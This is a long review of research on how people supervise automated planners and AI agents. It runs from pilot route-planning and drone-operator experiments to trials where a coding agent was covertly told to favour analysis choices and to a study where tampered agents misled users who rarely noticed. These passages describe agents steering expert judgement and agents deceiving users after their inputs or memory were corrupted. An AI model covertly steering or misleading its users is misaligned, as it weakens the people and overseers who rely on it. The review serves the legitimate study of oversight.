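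The computer's route finder treated the forecast as certain. It looked for a path clear of the predicted storms and did not account for the chance that a storm would grow or move differently. Layton and colleagues call this kind of weakness brittleness, meaning that a system gives poor answers in situations its designers did not allow for.

The flaw appeared on the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio. Thunderstorms were scattered over a large area, some reaching 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The computer automatically proposed an eastern route that passed between two severe storms and very close to the predicted position of an intense one. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are volatile, so the two storms could have merged across the path. A western route was clearly better, but the computer suggested it only to pilots who said they would accept light turbulence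 and rain. The weather map was available under all three designs, and experienced pilots know that such forecasts are uncertain.

The table shows how many of the ten pilots using each design made each choice.

| Flight | Choice | Sketching only | Proposal on request | Automatic proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland | Took the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Portland | Drew up routes in more than one direction | 4 | 0 | 0 |
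| Oakland | Took the more efficient northern way | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Oakland | Drew up routes in more than one direction | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Cheyenne | Took the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Cheyenne | Drew up routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Albuquerque | Took the northern way | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Albuquerque | Drew up routes in more than one direction | 6 | 5 | 9 |

On the Cheyenne flight, four of the ten pilots with an automatic proposal accepted the poor route, compared with one of the ten who only sketched. Smith, McCoy and colleagues say in a longer report on the experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. That ratio is unreliable with so few pilots. If five of the 20 were going to accept the poor route whichever design they had, chance alone would produce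 a gap this large about 30% of the time.

The Portland flight gives stronger evidence that the design affected the pilots' choices. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer took it. Only two of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose the same one, and six stayed further from the storm. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance. But all of these routes were reasonable, so the result does not show that the computer's proposal led pilots to worse choices.

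Computer proposals also prevented mistakes. On the Oakland flight, the storm looked smaller to the south, but the southern route had headwinds. Four pilots who sketched their routes went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three sketching pilots had not looked at the wind map. On the Cheyenne flight, one sketching pilot went east around the whole storm and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

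If the rates on the Oakland and Cheyenne flights held generally, an automatic proposal would save 40 pilots in 100 from an inefficient detour when it was good, and lead 30 more in 100 into a dangerous route when it was poor. If the dangerous route did 100 times as much harm as the detour, automatic proposals would do more good than harm only if fewer than about 1.3% of them were poor.

### How the proposal changed what pilots looked at

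Layton and colleagues asked the pilots to think aloud, which helped show how the designs affected their decisions. On the Portland flight, pilots who sketched their own routes had to choose each leg. At one waypoint north of the storm, they could turn towards the destination or carry on further before turning. To choose, they had to zoom in, and the enlarged map showed that the shorter leg passed close to the predicted storm. They then began to ask what would happen if the storm moved further north. Nearly all the pilots who received a finished route looked at it on the national map, where it appeared clear of the weather, and never examined that turn.

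The delivery operator sees her route in much the same way. The map shows one line across town, and nothing prompts her to ask what the market square will look like if the robot is ten minutes late.

On the Cheyenne flight, nine of the ten pilots given an automatic proposal drew up routes in more than one direction, more than in either other group. Several produced the western route, saw moderate turbulence in its last third and rejected it solely for that. They then returned to the computer's route without questioning the reliability of the forecast around it. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. A log of his session would show that he compared alternatives carefully, yet he still approved the poor plan.

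Layton and colleagues therefore considered "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. Dekker and Hollnagel criticized "complacency" on similar grounds, as a label that stands in for a cause. Layton and colleagues proposed that the pilots judged the alternative by a single criterion and treated the computer's route as the default, an explanation that is more specific and easier to test.

Making pilots plan the route themselves did not fully solve the problem. The only sketching pilot who took the eastern route chose it without any suggestion from the computer. At each waypoint he picked the next leg that seemed furthest from the nearest storm, and he never compared the whole route with a western one. Afterwards he said the western route was clearly better. Some pilots looked at the forecast map when they needed the current weather to plan the first part of the flight, apparently without realising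 which map they had open.

The researchers made a similar mistake. Before the experiment, they predicted in general terms that automatic proposals would discourage pilots from thinking about uncertain forecasts. But they did not foresee this on the Portland flight, because they had not worked through that turn in detail either. Developers who review a planner's output on a summary map could miss the same things as its users.

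The Albuquerque flight shows how hard it can be to define an error. Seventeen pilots went north of an isolated storm, ten went south and three kept to the original route. The northern route saved about 2% in fuel and three minutes, but the storm was slowly moving in that direction. Layton and colleagues could not say who was right, because pilots can reasonably differ on how much fuel a safety margin is worth. In such cases, researchers must decide which plans were errors before they can calculate a detection rate.

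The experiment had other limits. The Cheyenne flight always came third, after two flights in which the computer's route was sound, so the pilots may have been more willing to accept the third proposal than they would have been at the start. No one flew the plans, and the pilots faced no consequences for a poor choice.

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, a companion report, describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who help plan flights. Smith (1997) drew on both groups in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* and concluded that a suggestion shown early in a person's own evaluation can affect both how they assess the situation and which alternative they prefer. A poor suggestion can strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

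A person can be influenced in this way without trusting the system too much. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, participants calibrated their trust in a route-planning aid, but their performance still suffered. The paper suggests that they may have anchored on the aid's wrong answer, starting from it and not moving far enough away. Warning the delivery operator that one route in five is wrong might therefore correct her trust without correcting her decision about the route in front of her.

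### Advice on targets and vehicles

In 2007, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman had 18 people decide under time pressure which enemy target to engage and with which friendly unit. One kind of automation only organised the information, while three others also gave advice, ranging from a ranked list of options to a single recommendation. The automation was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

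When the automation was right, people decided faster than they did by hand. At 80% reliability, its mistakes reduced accuracy more when it gave advice than when it only organised information. At 60%, mistakes harmed performance with both kinds of support. This fits the flight-planning results and those of Onnasch and Wickens, who found the clearest harm when automation went on to choose the action. But even the more reliable system failed one time in five, far more often than a planner that a company would normally use.

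The experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, in which showing more of the reasoning did not prevent the extra misuse of reliable advice, also involved choosing between plans. The 193 participants had up to a minute in each of 120 missions to choose one of two unmanned vehicles. The computer recommended one after comparing the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery. Sometimes it left out a hazard on the vehicle's path or miscalculated its effect, for instance by adding 10 minutes for a storm that would cause a 14-minute delay. The correct figure was on the map, so participants could have found the mistake.

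A mistake in one travel time is similar to the error in the robot's canal speed. Gegoff and colleagues also allowed for the possibility that a wrong figure would not change the recommendation. They counted an acceptance as fully correct only if the participant chose the right vehicle and correctly judged whether the information was accurate. Without the second criterion, someone who approved a sound plan but missed the wrong travel time would have looked like a good supervisor, even though the same error might produce a bad plan on the next mission.

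Gegoff and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people supervised a simulated swarm of unmanned vehicles with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. With the more reliable automation, people accepted more good advice, but they also accepted more advice without verifying it, and misuse increased. Displaying the automation's reasoning did not change this effect. However, in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) found a generally beneficial trend for such displays across 17 experiments.

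In both experiments, participants made one decision at a time. The Gegoff participants also learned after every mission whether the information and the plan had been correct. An operator supervising a fleet must divide her time among many plans, often without such feedback.

### Vehicles per operator

Estimates of how many vehicles one person can manage range from three to fifteen, because researchers define "manage" differently. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, describe three layers of control proposed by Mary Cummings and colleagues. The innermost layer keeps the aircraft stable, the next steers it along its route, and the outermost manages the mission and the cameras or other equipment on board. One person can manage more vehicles when a machine handles more of the inner layers.

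| Number | What the operator did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 aircraft | Managed the mission and the equipment on board | Experiments by Porat and colleagues |
| 4–5 vehicles | Controlled highly autonomous vehicles | Cummings and colleagues, cited by Porat and colleagues |
| 12 vehicles | Exercised supervisory control | Cummings and Guerlain, cited by Porat and colleagues |
| 15 aircraft | Monitored their technical condition | Experiments by Porat and colleagues |

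The figure of 12 comes from an experiment that Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain published in 2007. They had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent new targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, performance and situation awareness were significantly worse. The results suggested that performance falls once operators are busy more than about 70% of the time. The missiles flew themselves and operators only had to reassign them, so the limit would be lower for vehicles that need more help.

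Porat and colleagues reached the figure of 15 by improving the display step by step and testing each version on the same five experienced military operators. In the first version, an operator supervised five aircraft by comparing readings on a screen with a paper checklist. The screen showed one aircraft at a time, and each took five minutes to check, so a full round took about 25 minutes. Operators found the work exhausting within an hour and couldn't imagine adding a sixth aircraft.

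The next version put all the aircraft on the screen at once and marked each reading as normal, a warning or a fault. A check now took two minutes per aircraft, and operators noticed most faults early, after about five seconds. They did as well with ten aircraft as with five. But before the researchers went beyond ten, they removed the two location readings to concentrate on the aircraft's technical condition. The limit of 15 is therefore a poor guide to how many routes someone can check. The study also had only five operators, who tried each new version at least a month after the last, so the benefit of the displays is hard to separate from that of practice.

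Porat and colleagues report that Peter Hancock and others objected to the search for a maximum number of aircraft per operator, arguing that showing one person can control several aircraft does not show that systems should be designed that way. The engineer John Senders replied that sensible displays would let one person monitor several aircraft efficiently, and that the ratio of aircraft to operators ceases to matter for a flexible team. Porat and colleagues found that teams generally did better than one person with the same number of vehicles. A single operator did better when the tasks were similar or the areas overlapped, because a team then had to put effort into coordination.

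### Consent, exception and time to check

The time available for each check also depends on whether the robots wait for the operator's approval (management by consent) or go ahead unless she vetoes the plan (management by exception).

Suppose an operator supervises 20 robots, and each needs a new plan after ten minutes of driving. A careful check takes one minute and finds 80% of the flawed plans. If no robot had to wait, two plans would arrive every minute, but the operator could carefully check only one.

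Under consent, she can keep her detection rate at 80%, but each robot gets a new plan only every 20 minutes and stands still for about half the time. Her employer will notice the idle robots and may press her to check faster. Under exception, the robots keep moving, but half the plans go ahead unchecked, so her detection rate is at most 40%. This arrangement will look more productive until the errors cause visible harm.

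With these figures, she can supervise seven robots if she is to be busy no more than 70% of the time. She can supervise only three if the planner requires a decision from her after every five minutes of driving instead of ten. Her workload therefore depends as much on how often the software replans as on the number of vehicles.

Experiments support some of this reasoning. Porat and colleagues report that Ruff and others compared management by consent, management by exception and manual control in a simulated search for targets with remotely operated vehicles. Performance was clearly better under management by consent than under the other two. The experiment measured mission performance, so it does not show how much of the advantage came from catching the automation's errors.

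Cummings and colleagues tested the effect of frequent replanning in a simulation where one person supervised a network of different types of unmanned vehicles. An automated planner assigned tasks to the vehicles and regularly prompted the operator to consider a new schedule. Rapid replanning raised the operators' workload and worsened the whole system's performance. Operators who ignored the prompts and imposed their own frequent changes did worse than those who worked more closely with the planner.

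Frequent intervention is therefore not in itself a sign of good oversight. When the planner assigns many vehicles to many tasks faster than a person can, each unnecessary change replaces its schedule with a worse one. Intervention helps when the operator has information the planner lacks, such as the market's opening hours. Operators who accept the planner's schedules will tend to do better in an experiment where its information is correct, and those who question them will do better in one with a planted error. Neither kind of experiment can show by itself how often operators should intervene.

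Calhoun and others, as summarised by Porat and colleagues, varied the level of automation in two related tasks, assigning sensor tasks to vehicles and planning the vehicles' routes. Operators did better on both tasks when the levels matched. When the levels differ, an operator may be unsure which decisions are waiting for her, and may assume that a vehicle is waiting for approval when it has already left.

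### People who saw the hazard and did not act

In a planning task, an operator can miss an error because she never looks in the right place. Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo tested whether looking in the right place is enough, in a study of 106 drivers published in 2018. The drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag in the road that the automation did not avoid.

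Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers told the drivers about the system's limits and their own responsibilities. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Victor and colleagues attributed this to expectation, arguing that the drivers saw the object but did not understand in time that they had to act. The experiment recorded where the drivers were looking, unlike the records of many real crashes, so simple inattention does not explain these 21 collisions.

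A driver has only seconds to respond, while the delivery operator has forty minutes. The extra time should help only once she realises that the robot will not correct the problem itself. If she notices that it is two minutes late at the footbridge but expects the software to adjust, she may watch the delay grow without acting.

In an experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016), a robot led each participant to a meeting room. For half of them, it performed badly on the way, for example by going into the wrong room first. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke. The robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, although the participants could have left by the door they had come in by. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had seen it make mistakes a few minutes earlier.

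In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave the way they had come. This goes against the usual finding that people lose confidence in a machine after seeing it fail. The robot was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", so participants may have thought it knew something about the fire that they did not. Some may also have suspected that the emergency was staged and that following the robot carried little risk. The result shows how readily people follow a machine in an unfamiliar situation, but it is weaker evidence of how trained supervisors behave when they have time to consult other information.

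### Faults that develop over time

Most of these experiments tested a single bad proposal or a sudden hazard. Layton and colleagues came closest to testing a long plan. Their sample routes took about four hours or more to fly, but the tool's weather forecast reached only one hour ahead, so the later part of a route depended on weather beyond the forecast. The experiment also ended once the pilot had chosen a route. One pilot chose the western route on the Cheyenne flight but said he might have to change it later, depending on the weather. The experiment did not measure whether he, or the pilots who took the eastern route, would have noticed the forecast going wrong in time, which is the central question in the delivery operator's case.

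Porat and colleagues did include faults that developed over time. With the original display, operators caught most technical faults late and took an average of 13 minutes to find the source. They took an average of three minutes to notice that an aircraft had left its planned route, by which time the deviation was obvious on a 1:50,000 map. At that scale, an aircraft drifting sideways at 2 metres per second would be only about 7 millimetres from its planned line after three minutes.

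The improved display helped operators catch technical faults within seconds, but it did not help them find the source of those faults or notice route deviations. Better detection of one kind of fault may therefore be little evidence of better detection of another, even when the same operators use the same display.

Warnings with fixed limits are also slow to reveal gradual change. The improved display warned when a reading differed from its normal value by 5%, so a reading that drifted by 0.1% a minute would take 50 minutes to trigger a warning. A later version added a graph of how a reading had changed over time, which could let an operator see the drift well before the warning appeared.

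Even these faults were easier to detect than the one in the market-square route. The map showed the aircraft's real position beside its planned path, so the operator could see the gap as soon as it was large enough. When the delivery operator approves her route, the robot has not moved, so she has no real position to compare with the forecast.

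## Experiments with AI agents and AI advice

A route planner offers the operator one route to accept or reject. An AI agent that analyses data makes a series of choices, such as what to measure and which cases to include, and its result depends on all of them. People usually assume that the expert still makes the choices that matter, while the agent writes the code and does the calculations. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, reported in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026).

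### A coding agent with a hidden preference

Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate a fictional farming cooperative's advisory programme. They had to work out whether the programme made farms more productive and recommend whether to expand it. According to the Mediafax news report *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, published in Romanian, all the analysts had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate what a programme caused from what would have happened anyway.

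The analysis involved four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. For each choice, the researchers picked one option at random and instructed the agent to favour it, without telling the analyst. The agent had to argue for its option without misrepresenting the data, and change its position if the evidence went against it. In a blog post about the trial, *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) counts five decisions, probably because he includes the final recommendation.

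These choices can change the conclusion. Suppose the programme raises yield per hectare by 6% but also raises farms' costs by 4%. Productivity then rises by 6% when measured as yield per hectare, but only by about 2% when measured as yield per unit of cost. The task's threshold is a 3–4% improvement, so the programme would pass on the first measure and fail on the second.

The method of comparison matters in a similar way. One option was to compare the farms' productivity after adjusting for known differences between them. The other was difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's productivity changed. If enrolled farms improved by 8% and the others by 3%, the programme's estimated effect is about 5 percentage points. This method assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the programme, whereas the first assumes that the analyst has measured every important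 difference. Experts can reasonably disagree about which assumption is safer.

On average, the analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. The table's figures for each choice come from Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report.

| Choice | Options | Agreed with the agent | Difference the agent made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost | 92% | 84 points |
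| Weighting | Two ways of weighting the data | 90% | 80 points |
| Method of comparison | Adjusted levels or difference-in-differences | 82% | 64 points |
| Farms covered | The whole cooperative or only enrolled farms | 81% | 62 points |

If the agent had no influence, agreement would average 50%, however popular one of the options was. For example, if 90% of analysts would measure yield per hectare whatever the agent said, 90% would agree with an agent that favoured this measure and 10% with an agent that favoured the other, which averages 50%.

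The last column measures the agent's influence more directly. It shows how much more often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative, assuming the agent favoured each equally often. For example, agreement would be 92% if 95% of analysts measured yield per hectare when the agent favoured it and 11% did so when the agent favoured the alternative.

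The result is too large to be explained by chance. Even if each analyst's four choices counted as only one observation, the margin of error around 86% would be about ±10 points. If the four choices were independent, about 55% of the analysts would have followed the agent on all four, compared with 6% if they had chosen at random.

### Analysts who already had a view

Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent made its case switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them.

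The 54-point gap probably combines two effects. An agent that disagrees can persuade people to change their minds, and one that agrees can discourage them from reconsidering, so the analysts might have switched more than 6% of the time without an agent.

These figures also suggest that the agent had more influence on analysts who had not stated a view. Because the agent's preference was random, it would have supported about half of the stated views and opposed the other half. Agreement with the agent would then be 94% when it supported the analyst's view and 60% when it opposed it, or 77% on average. Overall agreement was 86%, so it must have been higher when analysts had not stated a view. If they had stated a view on half of the choices, agreement on the rest would have been about 95%.

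According to Obozrevatel, the researchers' explanation is that experts do not always start with a position and often form one during the work. If the agent argues well for one option, they may adopt its assumptions without considering the alternative enough. Layton and colleagues saw something similar in pilots who received a finished route before they examined the forecast. In the agent trial, however, the researchers did not randomly assign analysts to state a view first. Those who stated one first may have been more confident or knowledgeable, so the trial does not show that asking analysts to do so would protect them.

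The analysts also may not have done anything wrong. An Italian news article, TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, argues that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument does not by itself mean giving up intellectual independence. People also change their minds after talking to a knowledgeable colleague. And an analyst who truly considers two options equally good loses nothing by accepting the agent's choice.

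But the same agent would have argued for the other option if the random draw had gone the other way, so its argument was not evidence that it had compared the two and found one better. Analysts who weighed both options themselves would have agreed with it much less than 86% of the time. The indifference argument also does not apply to people who had just stated a preference and then dropped it.

### Borrowed reasons

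After the task, the analysts explained their choices. 77% of them used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% explicitly attributed them to the agent. If both percentages refer to all the participants, at least 62% borrowed an argument without crediting the agent.

The trial did not establish whether people knew they were repeating the agent. An analyst who agrees with an argument after examining it may see no reason to say where she first read it. In a questionnaire at the end, 52% of respondents rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Yet according to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced those who acknowledged its leading role. Mediafax reports that people who followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the others.

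This creates a problem for organisations that ask supervisors to justify their approvals. Suppose the delivery company requires the operator to explain in a sentence why she approved each route. She writes that the market square will be quiet when the robot gets there, which she read in the planner's summary. Her manager may think her explanation confirms the planner's claim, although both rest on the planner's prediction. Like the pilots who "remembered" signs of an engine fire, she can be sincere without having checked anything.

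### The weaker effect on the final recommendation

The agent influenced the analysts' recommendations less than their choices of method. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of the analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. This difference was 18 points, while the average difference across the four choices of method was about 72.

According to the researchers, the effect was smaller because the analysts had calculated results by then and could compare them with the threshold. This suggests that a clear standard helps people resist a suggestion. A delivery operator with a rule such as "no route through the square after nine o'clock" might likewise rely less on the planner's recommendation.

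A fixed threshold offers less protection when the agent has already influenced the estimate it is applied to. The researchers acknowledged that the agent's earlier advice could have affected the calculations. In the trial, the random draws would have limited this effect, because some of the favoured options would have raised the estimate and others lowered it. In ordinary use, an agent may bias the estimate in the same direction every time.

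Suppose the estimated improvement is 3.5% in the middle of the reasonable range, and each of the four choices raises or lowers it by half a percentage point. If the agent's preferences are random, these changes cancel out on average. If the agent favours the higher option each time and the analyst follows it, the estimate rises to 5.5%, well above the threshold. If it favours the lower option each time, the estimate falls to 1.5%. A reviewer who examined the choices one at a time would find each of them defensible.

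The effect on the recommendation is also statistically uncertain. With 25 analysts in each group, the difference of 18 points would have a margin of error of about ±27 points. TecnoAndroid reports p-values for a fuller measure that also counted the option of prolonging the programme. The p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if the agent had no effect) was 0.037 in a simple comparison and 0.069 in the researchers' main model, which adjusted for some participant characteristics.

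Both p-values come from one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the direction the researchers expected. That is reasonable, since few people would expect an agent's advice to push analysts the other way. But a two-tailed test would roughly double both values, and neither would meet the conventional limit of 0.05. The data are consistent with either a substantial effect on the recommendation or no effect.

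### Deference is different from missing an error

The 86% figure measures deference, meaning how often the analysts' choices followed the agent's, and not the share of the agent's errors they would have missed. Both options were reasonable in every case, so an analyst who agreed with the agent all four times may have made no mistake. Measuring error detection would require cases in which the agent was wrong, and the trial's rules excluded the most obvious kinds of error. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, a Russian-language report, notes that the researchers prohibited the agents from misleading the analysts.

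In Skitka's experiment, by contrast, the aid gave wrong instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. A comparable test would make Claude Code count some farms twice, for example, and record how many analysts found the mistake. Analysts might do better in such a test than you would expect from the 86% figure, because someone who treats the choice of method as a matter of taste could still check every total carefully. They might also do badly, if relying on the agent's judgement leads them to rely on its arithmetic.

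The trial also matters for oversight because companies often want a human reviewer for a second, independent opinion. If her opinion mostly follows the agent's, her approval adds little information, even when neither has made an identifiable error.

This is more serious when many people use the same agent. Suppose ten research teams evaluate similar programmes, and each would have a 50% chance of measuring yield per hectare without an agent's help. The chance that all ten choose that measure is about 0.1%. If they all use an agent that favours it and follow the agent 92% of the time, the chance rises to about 43%. Readers could mistake the teams' agreement for independent support. The researchers warn that the preferences of AI systems could influence policy and research in this way, even though nobody chose those preferences.

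The 92% may be too high for ordinary work. The Insider and Obozrevatel report that the researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences to measure their influence. The researchers expect a weaker effect in daily use, depending on the analyst's own views, how clearly the task is defined and how the model behaves. The programme was also fictional, so no farmer would suffer from a poor recommendation. Usage logs of coding agents cover real work over longer periods, but unlike the random draw in this trial, they rarely show what a user would have decided if the agent had favoured something else.

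### The eleven analysts without an agent

Another 11 analysts did the same task without an agent. Their median time was 90 minutes, versus 65 for those who used one. Six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used an agent.

Chance alone would produce a gap in errors this large less than one time in a thousand. But the 11 analysts had chosen to work alone, and they had less experience on average. Mediafax reports that the researchers warned the groups were not directly comparable.

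In an extreme case, this alone could produce the observed result. Suppose inexperienced analysts make a serious error 60% of the time and experienced ones 5% of the time, with or without an agent. If ten of the 11 people working alone were inexperienced and only one of the other 50 was, we would expect about six errors in the first group and three in the second, which matches the result. The real groups were probably less lopsided, so the agent may well have prevented some errors. To find out how many, the researchers would have had to assign agents at random.

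The main result comes from comparing analysts randomly assigned an agent that favoured one option with analysts assigned an agent that favoured the other, so it does not depend on these 11 people. The lack of a proper control group weakens the claims about speed and quality, but not the 86% figure.

### Agents that mislead their users

The agents in Anthropic's trial told the truth, but *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when an agent misleads them because someone else has tampered with it. Its 303 participants worked with agents in nine simulated settings, including software development, healthcare, recruitment and travel planning. The researchers gave them ordinary goals, such as finding the best candidate for a job, and did not present the task as a security test, since that would have made them suspicious.

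Only 8.6% of the participants (about 26 people) noticed that something was wrong, and only 2.7% (about eight) correctly identified the problem. Most of those who became suspicious therefore could not have said what needed correcting. An operator in this position can stop the agent but does not know which of its earlier outputs are still safe to use.

The participants had expected to do much better. Almost all (97%) trusted AI agents, and 75.3% felt confident that they could recognise the risks. At least two-thirds of all participants were confident and still missed the deception, even if everyone who noticed it belonged to the confident group. A company choosing supervisors would therefore learn little by asking candidates whether they feel able to spot an agent's errors.

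Li and colleagues attribute the low rate partly to how people approach an agent. People have some reason to doubt an unexpected email, but someone who has given a task to an agent chose to involve it and mainly wants to know whether the work is finished. They also describe a narrowing of attention to the task, as happened with the chest scans in Shin's study, except that here it affected the people.

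In certain settings, technical experts were often more likely to be deceived than other participants. According to Li and colleagues, they relied on the agent's process and paid less attention to the content of its output. A programmer who sees sensible commands in a sensible order may infer that the result is right. This inference is risky for a long task, because sensible steps can follow from an early error.

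This finding seems to conflict with the survey by Horowitz and Kahn, in which excessive reliance levelled off among people who knew most about AI. But participants in that survey received only a single piece of advice about a picture, so experts saw no process that could impress them. Technical knowledge may help people judge how reliable AI advice is in general but mislead them when they read the log of a particular run.

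People whom the researchers classed as having a "security mindset", a habit of healthy scepticism and independent judgement, noticed the deception more often. Their average trust score was only slightly lower than the others' (3.68 compared with 3.96), so their behaviour during the task may have mattered more than their stated trust in the agent. Security warnings often increased people's trust, apparently because users took them as a sign of transparency.

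The 8.6% figure does not estimate how often supervisors catch ordinary errors. Five of the nine settings involved tampering with the information the agent received, three with its memory and one with its actions, so the average mostly reflects false information coming in. The researchers also designed the deceptions to be hard to see, unlike accidental errors. However, many of these agents correctly carried out a task that someone had corrupted at the start. An agent that builds on its own early mistake does much the same, and its user has just as little reason to suspect the later steps.

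Skitka's students caught a larger share of their aid's failures, but they had clear gauges, and the experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong. Participants in the newer study had less of both advantages, so the difference in results does not show that people rely more on AI agents than they did on older automation.

### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

A supervisor who cannot judge a plan should be able to say so and pass it to someone else. Chiara Marcoccia, Valerio Capraro and Walter Quattrociocchi tested how AI advice affects people's willingness to admit that they do not know something. According to TecnoAndroid, they ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in total and released the results in July 2026. Participants answered difficult questions and could always reply that they did not know. The AI advice they received was deliberately wrong.

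When people saw the AI's advice, they said "I don't know" far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence in their choices nearly doubled. The researchers call this pattern of accepting a plausible answer without checking it "epistemia".

Paying participants for right answers and penalising them for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation. The sums in such experiments are small compared with the cost of a real accident, so the results do not settle whether people would behave the same way with more to lose.

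The advice in these experiments was always wrong, so the drop in accuracy does not show that AI advice makes people less accurate overall. An invented example with 100 questions shows how correct and wrong advice could together affect accuracy.

| Advice | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Right | 90 | 5 | 5 |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, and "I don't know" counts as zero, people benefit from the advice as long as it is wrong less than about 48% of the time. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm, the limit falls to about 25%. Most useful systems would stay below both limits. But whenever such a system was wrong, the people relying on it would still be worse off than people without advice, because they would answer many questions that they would otherwise have left to someone else.

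For the delivery operator, "I don't know" would mean refusing to approve a route because she cannot tell how crowded the market square will be. Without a forecast, she might phone the market's manager. Once she sees a predicted arrival time and a picture of an empty square, she has an answer and may no longer notice that she has no independent knowledge of how crowded the square will be.

She also has time to look for other evidence, which most participants lacked. The questions were hard, and a person who does not know an answer has little basis for rejecting a suggestion. The experiments are therefore a better guide to plans that the supervisor cannot easily check than to plans she can check against a reliable gauge in view.

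### People judging a world model's predictions

World models predict the future, often as a video. Automation bias would extend to them if people approved bad robot plans with the prediction that they would have rejected without it. The human judges in *DreamTrue* and in the study by Duan and colleagues assessed predicted videos, but they did not have to decide whether a robot should carry out the plan.

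A direct test would compare supervisors who see the video with supervisors who see only the starting scene and the planned actions. Both groups would judge the same plans, some of which had failed when a real robot carried them out. Suppose 20 of 1,000 plans are flawed, and the groups decide as follows.

| Decision | Without the video | With the video |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans approved, out of 20 | 10 | 14 |
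| Sound plans rejected, out of 980 | 392 | 147 |

In this example, the video helps people tell good plans from bad ones. In signal detection terms, their average impressions of the two kinds of plan are about 0.5 standard deviations apart with the video and 0.25 without it. But the video also makes people more willing to approve any plan, so four more flawed plans get through. A useful test has to report both overall accuracy and the share of flawed plans that people catch, because here accuracy improves greatly while that share falls from 50% to 30%.

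The test would also have to separate how good a video looks from how accurate it is. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out that a model can capture the facts that matter for a decision and still produce poor pictures. A supervisor who judges by appearance could therefore reject a sound plan because its video is blurred, or approve a bad one because its video is sharp. Researchers could show some participants a blurred but accurate prediction and others a sharp but inaccurate one, and see whether their decisions follow sharpness or accuracy.

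The same article warns that the most important events, such as rare faults and safety-critical failures, may never appear in a model's training data. The model is likely to predict a normal outcome for those events. A test that used only common failures, such as a dropped piece of fruit, could therefore overestimate how well supervisors would handle events missing from the training data.

Finally, some of the flawed plans would have to go wrong gradually. A missed grasp happens at one moment, and a viewer may know where to look. For a gradual error like the one in the market-square route, the researchers would have to give participants an outside source, such as the market's opening hours, and record whether they consulted it before approving the plan.

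## Records and surveys of people supervising deployed systems

Most experiments on oversight last an hour or two, and participants know they are being studied. People who supervise automation at work do so for months, on tasks that matter to them. Companies that run coding agents can observe some of this supervision by recording when users approve, reject or interrupt an agent's actions.

### How supervision changes with experience

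Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. By default, users had to approve each of the agent's actions, but they could switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

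People may stop watching the agent as it proves reliable. Anthropic favours another explanation, that they stop approving every step but keep watching and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions would then be a sign of active monitoring.

But interruptions could rise even if people corrected the agent less. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by rejecting the request, so she has less need to interrupt. Suppose each turn contains five requests and she rejects 3% of them. She will reject at least one request in about 14% of turns. If she also interrupts 5% of turns, she corrects the agent in about 18% of turns. If she then switches to automatic approval and interrupts 9% of turns, she corrects the agent half as often as before, even though she interrupts it nearly twice as often.

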